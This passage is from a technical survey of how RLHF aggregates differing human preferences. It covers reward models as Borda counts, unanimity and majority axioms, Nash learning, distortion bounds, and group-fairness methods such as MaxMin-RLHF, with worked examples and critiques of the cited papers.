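If Ann may decide what she hears, "Ann only" is ruled out. If Bob may decide what he hears, "neither" is ruled out. Both prefer "Ann only" to "Bob only", so unanimity rules out "Bob only" as well, and no option is left. Mishra concludes that developers should align models with narrower groups. Separate models would let Ann and Bob each decide for themselves, but the outcome would be one that both like less than another. That seems acceptable when the shared preference is about what somebody else sees.

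### How shared parameters can overrule everyone

The Borda count never ranks a response below one that everyone likes less. But the proof that reward models follow the Borda count assumed that each response's score could be set independently, whereas a real reward model computes every score from the same parameters so that it can rate new responses. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) distinguishes between errors in such models caused by features too coarse to tell responses apart and errors caused by cycles. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, found that a reward model can contradict a unanimous preference even when the features distinguish all the responses and the majority preferences form no cycle.

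Ge and colleagues call their setting linear social choice. Each response has a known list of features, its score is a weighted sum of them, and training chooses only the weights. Each annotator also ranks responses by a weighted sum of these features, so the model could match any one annotator's ranking exactly. Ge and colleagues prove that unanimity can still fail if the loss is strictly convex, or if it is convex and never falls as the loser's lead grows, provided that a tie does not already give the lowest possible loss. The Bradley–Terry loss meets these conditions.

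A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose responses differ in practicality and caution, 70% of annotators care only about practicality and 30% care only about caution. The data contain three kinds of comparisons:

| Response 1's advantage in practicality | Its advantage in caution | Annotators who prefer it | Number of comparisons | Its lead in the fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −4 | 70% | 50 | 0.76 |
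| +3 | −6 | 70% | 50 | 0.90 |
| +1 | +1 | 100% | 1 | −0.40 |

A 70% vote corresponds to a lead of 0.85. Weighting practicality alone would make the lead in the second row three times that in the first, although the votes are the same. The only weights that give both rows a lead of 0.85 are about −0.28 for practicality and −0.28 for caution. Including the unanimous comparison moves the weights to −0.17 and −0.23, which are still negative. The fitted model therefore gives a lower score to a response that is better on both features, even though nobody dislikes either one.

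The problem is that votes record which response is better but not by how much, while a linear score difference grows with the difference in features. All comparisons also share the same two weights, which Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, compare to a limited budget. When annotators disagree, large weights increase the training loss. Comparisons have the most influence on the weights when the feature difference between the responses is large or points in a common direction. A unanimous comparison in a rare direction may have almost no influence.

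Lopsided data make the example easy to follow, but the theorem also holds when every pair gets the same number of comparisons, as in the proof by Ge and colleagues. In that proof, the unanimous comparison has little influence because its two responses are nearly identical.

The same theorem covers pairwise majority consistency. This condition requires the rule to choose the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and a linear reward can produce it. Training on majority votes restores this condition but not unanimity. Ge and colleagues prove that no linear rule can guarantee unanimity if it uses only which side has the majority in each pair. Sometimes no linear reward fits all the majorities, so the rule has to go against one, and its input doesn't distinguish a 51% majority from a unanimous one.

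Their alternative, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, uses both kinds of information. It considers only rankings that a linear reward can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Of the responses that can come first in such a ranking, it chooses the one with the most majority wins, then fills each later place the same way. A linear program can check whether a response can take a given place. The rule satisfies unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. It also ranks a response first whenever most annotators do, and a winning response still wins if an annotator moves it up their ranking.

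The rule needs only the unanimous pairs and the direction of each majority, not complete rankings, and developers could estimate these from samples. But it assumes that every annotator's preferences are linear. Without linearity, there may be no ranking left to choose from. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) drops that assumption. Its method lets each score deviate from the weighted sum and minimizes the total deviation needed to satisfy both conditions. These deviations aren't available for new responses, so a deployed model can use only the weights. A second version therefore also penalizes comparisons that the weights alone get wrong. On a real dataset with labels from individual annotators, its weights violated 16% fewer unanimous and majority preferences than an ordinary linear Bradley–Terry fit. The paper also points out a wrong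 but correctable value in the proof of the original theorem.

### Bigger reward models or better comparisons

Real reward models are far more flexible than a weighted sum, but Hollender and Kraiczy (ICLR 2026) show that flexibility alone does not guarantee that training preserves unanimous preferences. For polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, there is a dataset on which training reverses a unanimous preference, even with two features and three annotators. The same is true for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, under suitable limits on their parameters.

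The polynomial proof uses enough responses to determine every coefficient. It arranges them so that the best-fitting polynomial falls as either feature rises, then adds a near-copy of one response that is slightly better on both features. This takes *d*(*d* + 1) + 2 responses for degree *d*, or 112 for degree 10, so a larger model needs a larger counterexample. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that deeper networks, including transformers, have counterexamples too. These results don't show how often violations occur in practice, where developers don't choose features or responses to cause them.

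Changing the data works better, at least in theory. Each comparison can be represented by the difference between the two responses' features. If these differences all have the same length and point in all directions equally often, training satisfies unanimity even for pairs that nobody has compared. The proof requires linear rewards, at least two annotators with different preferences, and a convex loss that meets some mild conditions.

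This is because, by symmetry, an annotator's loss for weights of a given overall size depends only on the angle between the model's weights and her own. If the model got a unanimous preference wrong, turning its weights toward the direction everyone prefers would bring them closer to every annotator's weights and lower everyone's loss. The original weights therefore could not have been the best.

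The conference abstract of *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* said that uniform coverage would restore the guarantees in general. The longer version from November 2026 makes a weaker claim. Uniform directions are not enough if the comparisons' lengths vary with direction, and pairwise majority consistency can fail even in the ideal case. Developers can equalize lengths by rescaling each comparison during training. Covering all directions evenly would be much harder with thousands of features, and Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many comparisons it would take.

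Unanimity is also more relevant in their setting than in a crowd, because a thousand annotators rarely all prefer the same response. The "voters" here are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and one response may well be better on all of them.

### One annotator per comparison

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, try to explain why RLHF works so well despite violating so many conditions. They argue that the conditions usually hold in practice because only one annotator judges each pair. Every vote share is then 0 or 1, so the Borda count and Copeland's rule coincide. With free scores, the reward model satisfies pairwise majority consistency and ranks any Condorcet winner first.

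The assumption about labeling is often realistic, but the guarantee applies to the "majorities" in the data, each of which is one person's judgment. Suppose three randomly chosen people each judge a different pair of the answers about car-free streets. Broad expansion, the true Condorcet winner, wins both of its comparisons only 36% of the time. Exemptions come first 40% of the time, and in the remaining 24% the three labels form a cycle and all the scores are equal. The reward model reflects the labels in every case, but it usually doesn't reflect the population's majorities.

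In the InstructGPT procedure, one person ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, and developers turned the ranking into pairwise comparisons. If the reward model could score each prompt's responses independently of other prompts, it would reproduce that person's ranking, making her a dictator in Arrow's sense for that prompt. In practice, the model shares parameters across prompts, so other annotators' judgments on similar prompts also affect the scores. Disagreement between annotators therefore reappears in the pooled data, and so does the averaging that the one-annotator assumption was supposed to remove.

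Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the result is fragile. Unanimity still fails, since a cycle of three labels gives equal scores even though all the available labels for each pair agree. They call the good behavior "largely incidental", a by-product of the cost of labeling. They recommend that developers who collect several judgments per pair train on majority votes. With complete rankings and free scores, this satisfies unanimity as well as the majority conditions. They don't test whether any of these conditions explains RLHF's success, so that claim remains a conjecture.

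### Majorities, minorities and shares

These theorems do not address proportionality. Unanimity protects a group only when everyone else agrees with it, and the majority conditions protect only majorities. Suppose 51% of annotators rank three responses in the order ABC and 49% rank them CBA. Pairwise majority consistency then requires the order ABC, which puts the favorite of almost half the annotators last. The rule does not use any information about who belongs to the 49%.

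Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that pairwise majority consistency is desirable, for a related reason. When two blocs disagree, a bloc that grows from 49% to 51% goes from having no say in their disputes to deciding all of them, and one might prefer a gradual change.

The conditions also concern only the order of the scores, not the probabilities in the final policy. If annotators split 60–40 between two answers, the policy can give the answers in that proportion or nearly always give the majority's answer, and every condition above allows both. Xiao and colleagues prefer the 60–40 policy, because always giving the majority's answer ignores the other 40%. They propose a separate condition, group preference matching, which standard RLHF does not satisfy. It divides annotators into internally consistent groups and requires each group's share of the policy's probability to equal its share of the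 annotators.

With three responses, proportionality and majority rule can conflict. If 51% of people rank the responses ABC and 49% rank them CBA, proportional shares of favorites would be 51% for A, 49% for C and nothing for B. But majority rule requires scores in the order ABC, and a policy trained on those scores, starting with equal odds for each response, must give C less probability than B, and so less than a third. Anyone who wants one model to answer in proportion to people's favorites therefore has to give up pairwise majority consistency. Proportionality does not conflict with unanimity, because a response that everyone likes less than another is nobody's favorite and its proportional share is already zero.

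## Nash learning: choosing a policy by pairwise majorities

When majority preferences form a cycle, a reward model has to contradict at least one of them, because scores put responses in a single order. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proposes replacing the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses to a prompt and estimates P(y ≻ y′), the share of annotators who prefer the first. The estimates for different pairs don't have to fit a single order, so the model can reproduce a cycle.

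### A game between policies

Imagine that two policies, π and π′, answer the same prompt and a random annotator picks the better answer. Write P(π ≻ π′) for the chance that π wins. Nash learning looks for the policy that solves

max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′),

which is the policy with the best chance of winning against its most dangerous opponent. Every policy wins half the time against a copy of itself, so none can guarantee more than 50%. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that some policy guarantees exactly 50%. If both players use it, neither gains by switching, so it is a Nash equilibrium. With a finite list of responses and no penalty for drifting from the starting model, this policy is a maximal lottery, one that no other lottery beats on average.

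In Mishra's example of a cycle, 55% of annotators prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C and 70% prefer C to A. The margins (the share in favor minus the share against) are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. Let a, b and c be the probabilities that a lottery gives to A, B and C.

| Opponent's constant answer | The lottery's average margin |
|---|---|
| A | 0.4c − 0.1b |
| B | 0.1a − 0.5c |
| C | 0.5b − 0.4a |

A maximal lottery needs all three margins to be at least zero. The last row requires b ≥ 0.8a, the middle row requires 0.8a ≥ 4c, and the top row requires 4c ≥ b. All three hold only if b = 0.8a = 4c. Since the probabilities sum to 1, the lottery is 50% A, 40% B and 10% C.

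A gets half of the probability, although only 30% of annotators rank it first and the standard reward model scores it lowest of the three. The probabilities aren't proportional to first-place rankings because each response's probability depends on the margin between the other two. A's is high because B beats C by a large margin.

If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery puts all its probability on that response. In the example about car-free streets, 60% of annotators prefer broad expansion to each alternative, so Nash learning would always recommend it, as it would with a majority of 51%. The standard reward model favored exemptions instead.

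Exact duplicates of an answer don't change the total probability it gets. If annotators are evenly split between four wordings of the broad-expansion answer, the four together still get all the probability. But Halpern and colleagues note that near-duplicates can change the lottery, however close they are to the original. Suppose a reworded copy of A does as well as A against everything else and beats A itself by 50.1% to 49.9%. The copy then gets all of A's probability.

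In practice, developers approach the equilibrium through repeated play. The 2023 procedure draws a prompt, generates one response from the current policy and one from an opponent, and adjusts the policy to favor responses that win more than half the time. Later methods often use the policy's own earlier versions as opponents. Both players also pay a price β for drifting from the starting model π₀, so the payoff becomes

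P(π ≻ π′) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) + β · KL(π′ ‖ π₀).

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that there is exactly one equilibrium with this penalty, because the payoff is strictly concave in one policy and strictly convex in the other. If two responses start out equally likely and the vote is 60–40, the equilibrium gives the majority's response 73% of the probability at β = 0.1 and more than 99.99% at β = 0.01. As with a reward model, the minority's share depends on a setting, here β, that is unrelated to the minority's size.

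### What one comparison per person hides

Nash learning and standard reward learning both use only the share of annotators who prefer each response to each rival. To see what these shares leave out, suppose that utilities run from 0 to 1 and that each person has their own Bradley–Terry model. A person with utilities u(y) and u(y′) then chooses y over y′ with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−η · (u(y) − u(y′)))).

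The noise parameter η measures how reliably people choose the response they like better. At η = 5, someone picks a response that is better by 1 in 99.3% of cases, and one that is better by 0.1 in 62%. Three very different populations then produce the same vote between A and B:

| Population | Share choosing A | Average utility of A | Average utility of B | Same choice if asked twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
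| Everyone values both at 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Half value A at 1 and B at 0, half the reverse | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 99% |
| 20% value A at 1 and B at 0, 80% value A at 0 and B at 0.1 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.08 | 62% |

In the first population, serving A gives everyone 0.5. In the second, it gives half of the people 1 and the other half nothing. In the third, A is worth two and a half times as much as B on average, but the many people who slightly prefer B cancel out the few who strongly prefer A. Asking more people one question each would not help developers tell these populations apart, but asking each person twice would, provided that the two answers are independent and the developers record that they came from the same person.

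Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) prove a general result of this kind in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, and that everyone's weights have the same overall size. They also assume that the developers can keep drawing new people from the population and can produce pairs of responses that differ in any combination of features. One comparison per person is then enough to find the population's average weights, and so the response with the highest average utility, but not how far people's utilities spread around the average. Two comparisons per person are enough to find the entire distribution of weights.

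For example, suppose half of one population wants long answers, half wants short ones, and nobody cares about formality. In a second population, half want formal answers, half want informal ones, and nobody cares about length. Developers ask people in both populations to compare a long formal answer with a short informal one, and a long informal answer with a short formal one. Each vote splits 50–50 in both populations. But each person in the first population chooses either the long answer both times or the short answer both times, while each person in the second chooses one long answer and one short one. If developers know which votes came from the same person, they can tell that length divides the first population and doesn't matter to the second.

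The positive result for one comparison relies on the assumption about equal weights, which excludes populations in which a few people care far more than the rest. The result is therefore consistent with the table, where the vote is tied despite a large difference in average utility. The assumption is strong for questions that matter much more to one group than to another.

Knowing the whole distribution would let developers optimize other goals, such as average utility minus a penalty for inequality. Ge and colleagues also show that one comparison per person is enough if people respond only when their preference is strong. The number of people needed grows polynomially with the number of features, so language models could still require many people. The distribution might show that 12% of people have certain tastes, but not whether those people are young rural women, unless developers also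 record group membership.

### How much welfare a method can lose

Even if comparisons don't identify the best policy, a method may still come close to it. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the worst-case loss for a single prompt. Write W(π) for the average utility that policy π gives the population. The distortion of a training method is the largest possible value of

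W(best permitted policy) / W(learned policy),

over all populations, starting models and limits on how far the policy may drift. The learned policy uses an unlimited number of comparisons, and the best permitted policy is chosen with full knowledge of everyone's utilities under the same drift limit. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that the method can lose half of the achievable welfare.

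Some loss is unavoidable when each person makes only one comparison. Take the third population in the table, and suppose there are thousands of responses, one of which is like A while all the others are like B. Every vote is tied, so a method can only guess which response is A, and it will almost always serve one worth 0.08 instead of 0.20. If the majority's preference is even weaker and the minority correspondingly smaller, the ratio rises toward

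D(η) = (η/2) · (1 + e^−η) / (1 − e^−η).

When each person gives only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below D(η). With several comparisons per person, a method that uses the links between one person's answers might do better. But the bound still applies to any rule that gives no more than an equal share of the probability to a response that loses to every rival. Standard reward learning without a drift limit and Nash learning are both such rules.

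Nash learning achieves this bound exactly. The proof replaces the curved Bradley–Terry formula with a straight-line limit. For any two utilities between 0 and 1,

P(y ≻ y′) − 1/2 ≤ η · (L · u(y) − ℓ · u(y′)),

where L = 1/4 is the slope of the logistic curve at zero and ℓ is its average slope between 0 and η. Because the right-hand side is linear, it can be averaged over people and responses. Now let the Nash policy play against the best permitted policy. It wins at least half the time, so L · W(Nash) − ℓ · W(best) cannot be negative. The ratio of the two welfares is therefore at most L/ℓ, which equals D(η). This argument works for any starting model, any drift limit and any way of choosing pairs, as long as every pair has some chance of being compared.

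| η | Chance of choosing a response that is better by 1 | Best possible distortion, achieved by Nash learning | Upper bound for standard reward learning with no drift limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The worst case gets worse as annotators become more reliable, which corresponds to a larger η. When η is small, a person's chance of choosing a response rises almost in proportion to how much more she likes it, so vote shares reflect the strength of preferences. As η grows, people with slight preferences come to answer almost as predictably as people with strong ones, and vote shares lose much of that information.

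Without a drift limit, standard reward learning always serves the response with the highest Borda score. Its distortion is at most D(η)², as in the last column, and for large η it is at least about η, twice the optimum. With a drift limit, it can grow exponentially with η. Suppose that η = 10 and there are three responses:

| | Utility for 99.9% of people | Utility for 0.1% of people | Average utility | Share preferring it to C |
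|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.06% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.10% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.999 | – |

Suppose also that C appears in the comparison data 1,200 times as often as A or B. The scores of A and B then depend almost entirely on how often they beat C, and B beats it slightly more often because a few people like B very much. This matters if the starting model almost never produces C and the drift limit keeps C rare, because the policy then has to choose between A and B. Standard training chooses B, although A is worth a hundred times as much on average.

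Nash learning would choose A, since 73% of annotators prefer it to B. But only about one in 720,000 comparisons would be between A and B, so the guarantee would require an enormous amount of data.

### A partial defense of the standard method

That example depends on a large mismatch between the responses that annotators compare and those that the starting model produces. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens without one. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) showed that the mismatch causes the exponential loss. The paper analyzes standard reward learning with clipped rewards, meaning that extreme scores are capped. Let B bound the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the comparison data and its frequency in the starting model's output. In a representative range of drift penalties, the distortion is of order η · B, up to logarithmic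 factors. When the two frequencies are equal for every response, it is of order η, the same rate as for Nash learning.

B grows slowly because it is a logarithm. A thousandfold ratio gives a B of 6.9, and a millionfold ratio gives 13.8. Oko and colleagues conclude that the loss is relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme, and that diverse preferences alone do not usually make RLHF break down.

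This removes the most alarming argument against the standard method but does not make it equal to Nash learning. Distortions that grow at "the same rate" can still differ by a constant factor, and a distortion that grows with η can still be large. Developers come close to the favorable case if annotators compare the starting model's own responses, but may be far from it if the developers reuse comparisons of other models' answers. Data that is better for discovering disagreement, such as the deliberately varied responses in Meta's Community Alignment dataset, may therefore fit the theorem's assumptions less well.

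### One policy for people with different rewards

So far, the goal has been to maximize average utility. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, argue that there is little alternative to this goal if a single policy must be based on people's choices. They divide people into types, each with its own reward function. In a Bradley–Terry model, adding a constant to all of one type's rewards doesn't change that type's choices, so a sensible goal should not depend on such constants.

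Suppose type 1 values two responses at 3 and 1, and type 2 values them at 0 and 1. A policy that maximizes the lower of the two rewards picks the second response. Adding 5 to both of type 2's rewards makes it pick the first, although nobody's choices have changed. The average favors the first response in both cases. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of the types' rewards avoid this problem. They choose the average because other weights would count people unequally, but they acknowledge that policymakers might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

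Anonymous comparisons do not reveal which response has the highest average reward. One of their examples concerns summaries, with three equally common types of reader:

| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

Medium-length summaries have the lowest average but the highest Borda score, so standard training favors them. Nash learning does no better. With Bradley–Terry choices, the medium summary beats each of the others by 50.3% to 49.7%, which makes it the Condorcet winner, so Nash learning without a drift penalty would always choose it.

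Standard training also depends on which responses annotators compare. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for political groups from 1,519 questions in Pew surveys and found that a different mix of comparisons could change the Borda ranking for 306 of the questions and the top answer for 136. The maximal lottery avoids this weakness because it depends only on the vote for each pair, not on how often annotators compare that pair.

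Knowing more about the annotators helps, but how much depends on what developers record. If they know only which pairs of judgments came from the same person, they can estimate how much people disagree and correct for it. Suppose half of the population gives a response a lead of 2 and the other half is indifferent. A standard fit equates the average lead of 1 with a 73% vote, but the actual vote is 69%, so the fit would infer a lead of only 0.8. Shirali and colleagues add a term for the variance of the leads, which lowers the predicted vote for an average lead of 1 to 68.6%. The correction is approximate and becomes less accurate when people disagree strongly.

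If one person of every type judges every pair, developers can recover the optimal policy exactly, given enough data, by training only on unanimous judgments. For each type, the odds of choosing y over y′ are exp(lead). The odds that all types choose y rather than all choosing y′ are the product of these, or exp(sum of the leads). That sum is the average lead times the number of types, so the average can be recovered from the unanimous judgments. But the method discards every comparison on which the types disagree. If each type is evenly split, three types agree a quarter of the time and ten types agree 0.2% of the time. With hundreds of intersections of age, gender and region, almost no comparisons would be left.

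Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any method that trains the policy directly on the comparisons and still finds the optimum must waste data in this way. The alternative is to train a separate reward model for each type and average their scores. This uses all the data, but each type needs enough data to train its own model.

The unanimity method was tested by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B for three simulated types that preferred long, short and medium-length text. Agreement with the true average reward rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for policies trained directly on comparisons. But the simulation drew new judgments for each pair until all three types agreed, so the results do not reflect the data that would be lost by discarding disagreements.

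### What a good average promises to a group

All these guarantees are about average welfare across the whole population. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that Nash learning's guarantee does not extend to subgroups. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) similarly examines what causes the losses for each person or group, instead of measuring only the total.

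Suppose that young women, young men, older women and older men are equally numerous. Young women get a utility of 1 from response B and 0 from response A, and everyone else gets the reverse. A majority prefers A, so Nash learning without a drift penalty always serves it:

| | Always A | Lottery with 75% A and 25% B |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| Women | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Young people | 0.5 | 0.5 |
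| Young women | 0 | 0.25 |

Always serving A gives the highest average utility that any lottery can achieve, so the ratio of best to actual welfare is 1, the best possible value. Young women get nothing under this policy. The proportional lottery would give them something, but it counts as worse because it lowers the average. Checking women and young people separately would not reveal the difference, since each group averages 0.5 under both policies. Only a group-conditioned policy could give everyone a utility of 1.

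## MaxMin-RLHF: training for the worst-off group

A policy that maximizes average welfare can leave a group with nothing, as happened to the young women who preferred response B. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proposed training the policy for whichever group is currently worst off. They motivated the method with a theorem, which they present as showing that a single reward cannot align a model with diverse groups.

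### What the theorem rules out

In the theorem's setting, each group has its own reward function, and so its own probability of preferring one response to another. Developers pool everyone's comparisons and fit one reward model to them. The pooled data reflect the average of the groups' probabilities, weighted by how many labels each group supplied. If the model can assign any score to each response, it ranks responses by their Borda count.

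Suppose a group that supplies 10% of the labels prefers A to B 90% of the time, while everyone else prefers A 20% of the time. In the pooled labels, A is preferred 27% of the time, which is 7 points from the majority's rate and 63 points from the minority's. With two groups, a group's distance from the pooled rate always equals the difference between the groups' rates (here 70 points) times the other group's share of the labels.

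Chakraborty and colleagues turn this distance into a lower bound on the alignment gap, which is how much worse a group does under the trained policy than under the policy that would suit it best:

gap ≥ C · ε · (1 − η) / β².

Here η is the group's share of the labels, ε measures how distinctive its preferences are (0.7 in the example), β sets the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and C combines several technical constants. The gap therefore grows as a group's preferences become more unusual and as its share shrinks. With more than two groups, the proof covers only the group whose preferences lie farthest from the others', called the minority regardless of its size. The proof also assumes that rewards are weighted sums of features. Its last step omits a square by mistake. The factor should be (ε(1 − η))², which is 0.40 in the example instead of 0.63. The corrected bound still rises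 with ε and falls with η, but it is weaker than the published version.

The result is also narrower than the word "impossibility" suggests, because its benchmark is each group's own best policy. When groups want different things, any policy that gives everyone the same lottery falls short of that benchmark for some group. That includes the policy the paper recommends, since Chakraborty and colleagues still want "a single model" for everyone.

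A single reward can produce almost any compromise between groups, because any policy π that gives every response some probability is the best policy for the reward β · log(π/π₀), where π₀ is the starting model. The theorem shows only that fitting the reward to pooled labels favors the groups that supplied most of them.

### Finding the groups and serving the lowest

The remedy has two stages. The first uses expectation-maximization, a standard method for sorting data into clusters when the memberships are unknown. Developers choose the number of groups and create a reward model for each. They assign every annotator to the model that makes that person's choices most probable, refit each model on its own annotators, and repeat until the assignments stop changing. They need to know which judgments came from the same person, but not anyone's age or gender. The members of each resulting group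 share opinions, and each person belongs to exactly one group.

In the second stage, the developers estimate each group's average reward under the current policy and find the lowest. They update the policy to raise that group's reward, minus the usual penalty for drifting. When another group falls to the bottom, the updates switch to that one. The aim is the policy that solves

max over π of min over groups u of (average of r_u) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

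The solution is the policy that ordinary training would produce from a weighted average of the groups' rewards, with the weights chosen to make the best achievable result as low as possible. These weights do not depend on group sizes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts MaxMin-RLHF among the methods that make the aggregation rule more explicit than pooling does, but says that some of the links to social choice theory are not yet settled practice.

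MaxMin-RLHF has to compare rewards between groups to find the one with the lowest reward, so it is open to Shirali and colleagues' objection that adding a constant to one group's rewards can change which group is lowest.

### The original experiments

The first experiment used GPT-2, already an old model in 2024, to write movie reviews. In the simulated population, 80% preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Training on a single pooled reward produced positive but long reviews. MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short, which was possible because the two preferences are compatible.

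The second experiment used Tulu2-7B. GPT-4 simulated the annotators, who formed three pairs of groups with conflicting instructions, such as preferring answers that an elementary school student could understand or answers that only a PhD student could. For that pair, a single reward model trained on equal numbers of annotators from both groups predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. With ten times as many annotators from the first group, it predicted 72% of that group's choices and 42% of the smaller group's.

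GPT-4 also judged the trained policies against the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts. Each cell gives the win rates by the first and second group's standards:

| | Elementary / PhD level | Concise / informative | Friendly / unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

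The contrast with the last row is large, but the middle row is the fairer comparison because the paper describes learning the MaxMin rewards from an even mix of the two groups. MaxMin-RLHF leads the middle row by 1 to 8 points. With only 50 prompts, differences of that size could easily be chance, although MaxMin-RLHF is ahead in all six.

This experiment therefore did not test the method on a small minority. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the movie-review experiment with different group sizes and found that under MaxMin-RLHF the two groups came close to parity only once the minority reached about 20%. With a smaller minority, the policy served that group much worse than a policy trained on the true rewards would have. MaxMin-RLHF gives a small group full weight but has to estimate what the group wants from the group's own few labels, so the estimate can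 be far off.

Mukherjee and colleagues' method assumes that groups share some preferences. It learns a common set of features from everyone's comparisons and uses each group's data only to weight those features. They report win rates up to 20% higher than MaxMin-RLHF's, with the clearest gains when the minority was small.

### Putting the group in the prompt

In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) start from known groups and add each group's name to the prompt. They train the resulting group-conditioned policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, to minimize the largest loss of any group. After each comparison, the algorithm raises the weight of that comparison's group by a factor that grows with the loss, then rescales all the weights to sum to one. It also corrects for the amount of data, so that a group does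 not lose influence because it supplied few comparisons.

However, if the policy can give each group its own lottery, the groups have no conflict. Ramesh and colleagues prove that the best policy for the worst-off group is then the same as the ordinary one, which gives every group the best lottery for its own reward. The extra weight matters only because a real model has limited data and uses the same parameters for all groups.

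They tested the method on Gemma-2B with survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, which supplied between 309 and 712 questions each. It improved accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the differences between countries. The two countries that started out worst were the second and fifth groups. If the groups are numbered in the order the paper lists the countries, these were Egypt and Japan, and since Japan had the most data, a group can be badly served without being small.

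In the training data, each country's most common answer counted as the winner, so citizens who disagreed with it had no influence. Training for the worst-off country therefore did not protect minorities within it.

Ramesh and colleagues concede that training for the worst case may be "overly conservative" and lower average performance. They suggest minimizing a mixture of the average loss and the largest loss, but do not settle how to choose the proportions. Brodkey and colleagues add that a group can still be far from its own best result even when another group's loss is larger.

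### Later comparisons of aggregation rules

*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) studies a setup in which each group keeps its data and sends only reward scores to a central server. The server takes the minimum, average or maximum of these scores, or uses an adaptive rule that gives more weight to groups with low past scores. The groups were the countries in Pew's Global Attitudes surveys, and each country's scores came from a small model that predicted that country's answers. A two-billion-parameter Gemma model had to produce one set of answers for all countries.

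When the model estimated how popular each survey answer was, the four rules scored nearly the same on the measures they were trained on. They differed more when the model ranked the answers. The table shows results for a reward that gives credit for each answer the model puts in the same position as the country's own ranking does. The fairness index is 1 when all countries score equally.

| Rule for combining scores | Fairness index | Average score | Lowest country's score |
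|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Maximum | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Minimum | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.44 |

The minimum rule did worst in every column, including the one it was supposed to improve. (The paper's discussion gives 0.61 as the adaptive rule's lowest score, but the results table lists 0.61 as its average.) The differences in the last column are small, and Srewa and colleagues warn that countries may agree unusually often in this dataset.

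Their minimum rule also differs from MaxMin-RLHF because it takes the lowest group score for each response instead of comparing the groups' averages. If two groups have opposite favorites, every response scores zero for at least one group, so a policy that alternates between the favorites scores no higher than one that always serves the same group.

Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, tested only the first stage, learning separate rewards. They simulated 60 raters, split equally between those who preferred concise, detailed and technical answers, who made 971 comparisons on 20 prompts. One pooled reward model predicted 46.9% of choices correctly, while separate models for three clusters of raters predicted 67.9%. The gap between the best- and worst-predicted groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

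Gopinadh and colleagues describe this as a majority dominating two minorities, but each group had 20 raters, so the experiment did not measure the effect of group size. The pooled model did worse than chance, which makes it a weak baseline. The results support separating groups that disagree, but the researchers did not train a policy, so they did not test whether to serve the worst-off group first.

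### Ninety percent against ten

Suppose 90% of people want response A, 10% want response B, and everyone gets a utility of 1 from their favorite and 0 from the other. Without a penalty for drifting, three common aims lead to three different lotteries:

| Aim | Share of A | Share of B | Majority's utility | Minority's utility | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average welfare | 100% | 0% | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |
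| Proportional shares | 90% | 10% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| Max-min | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

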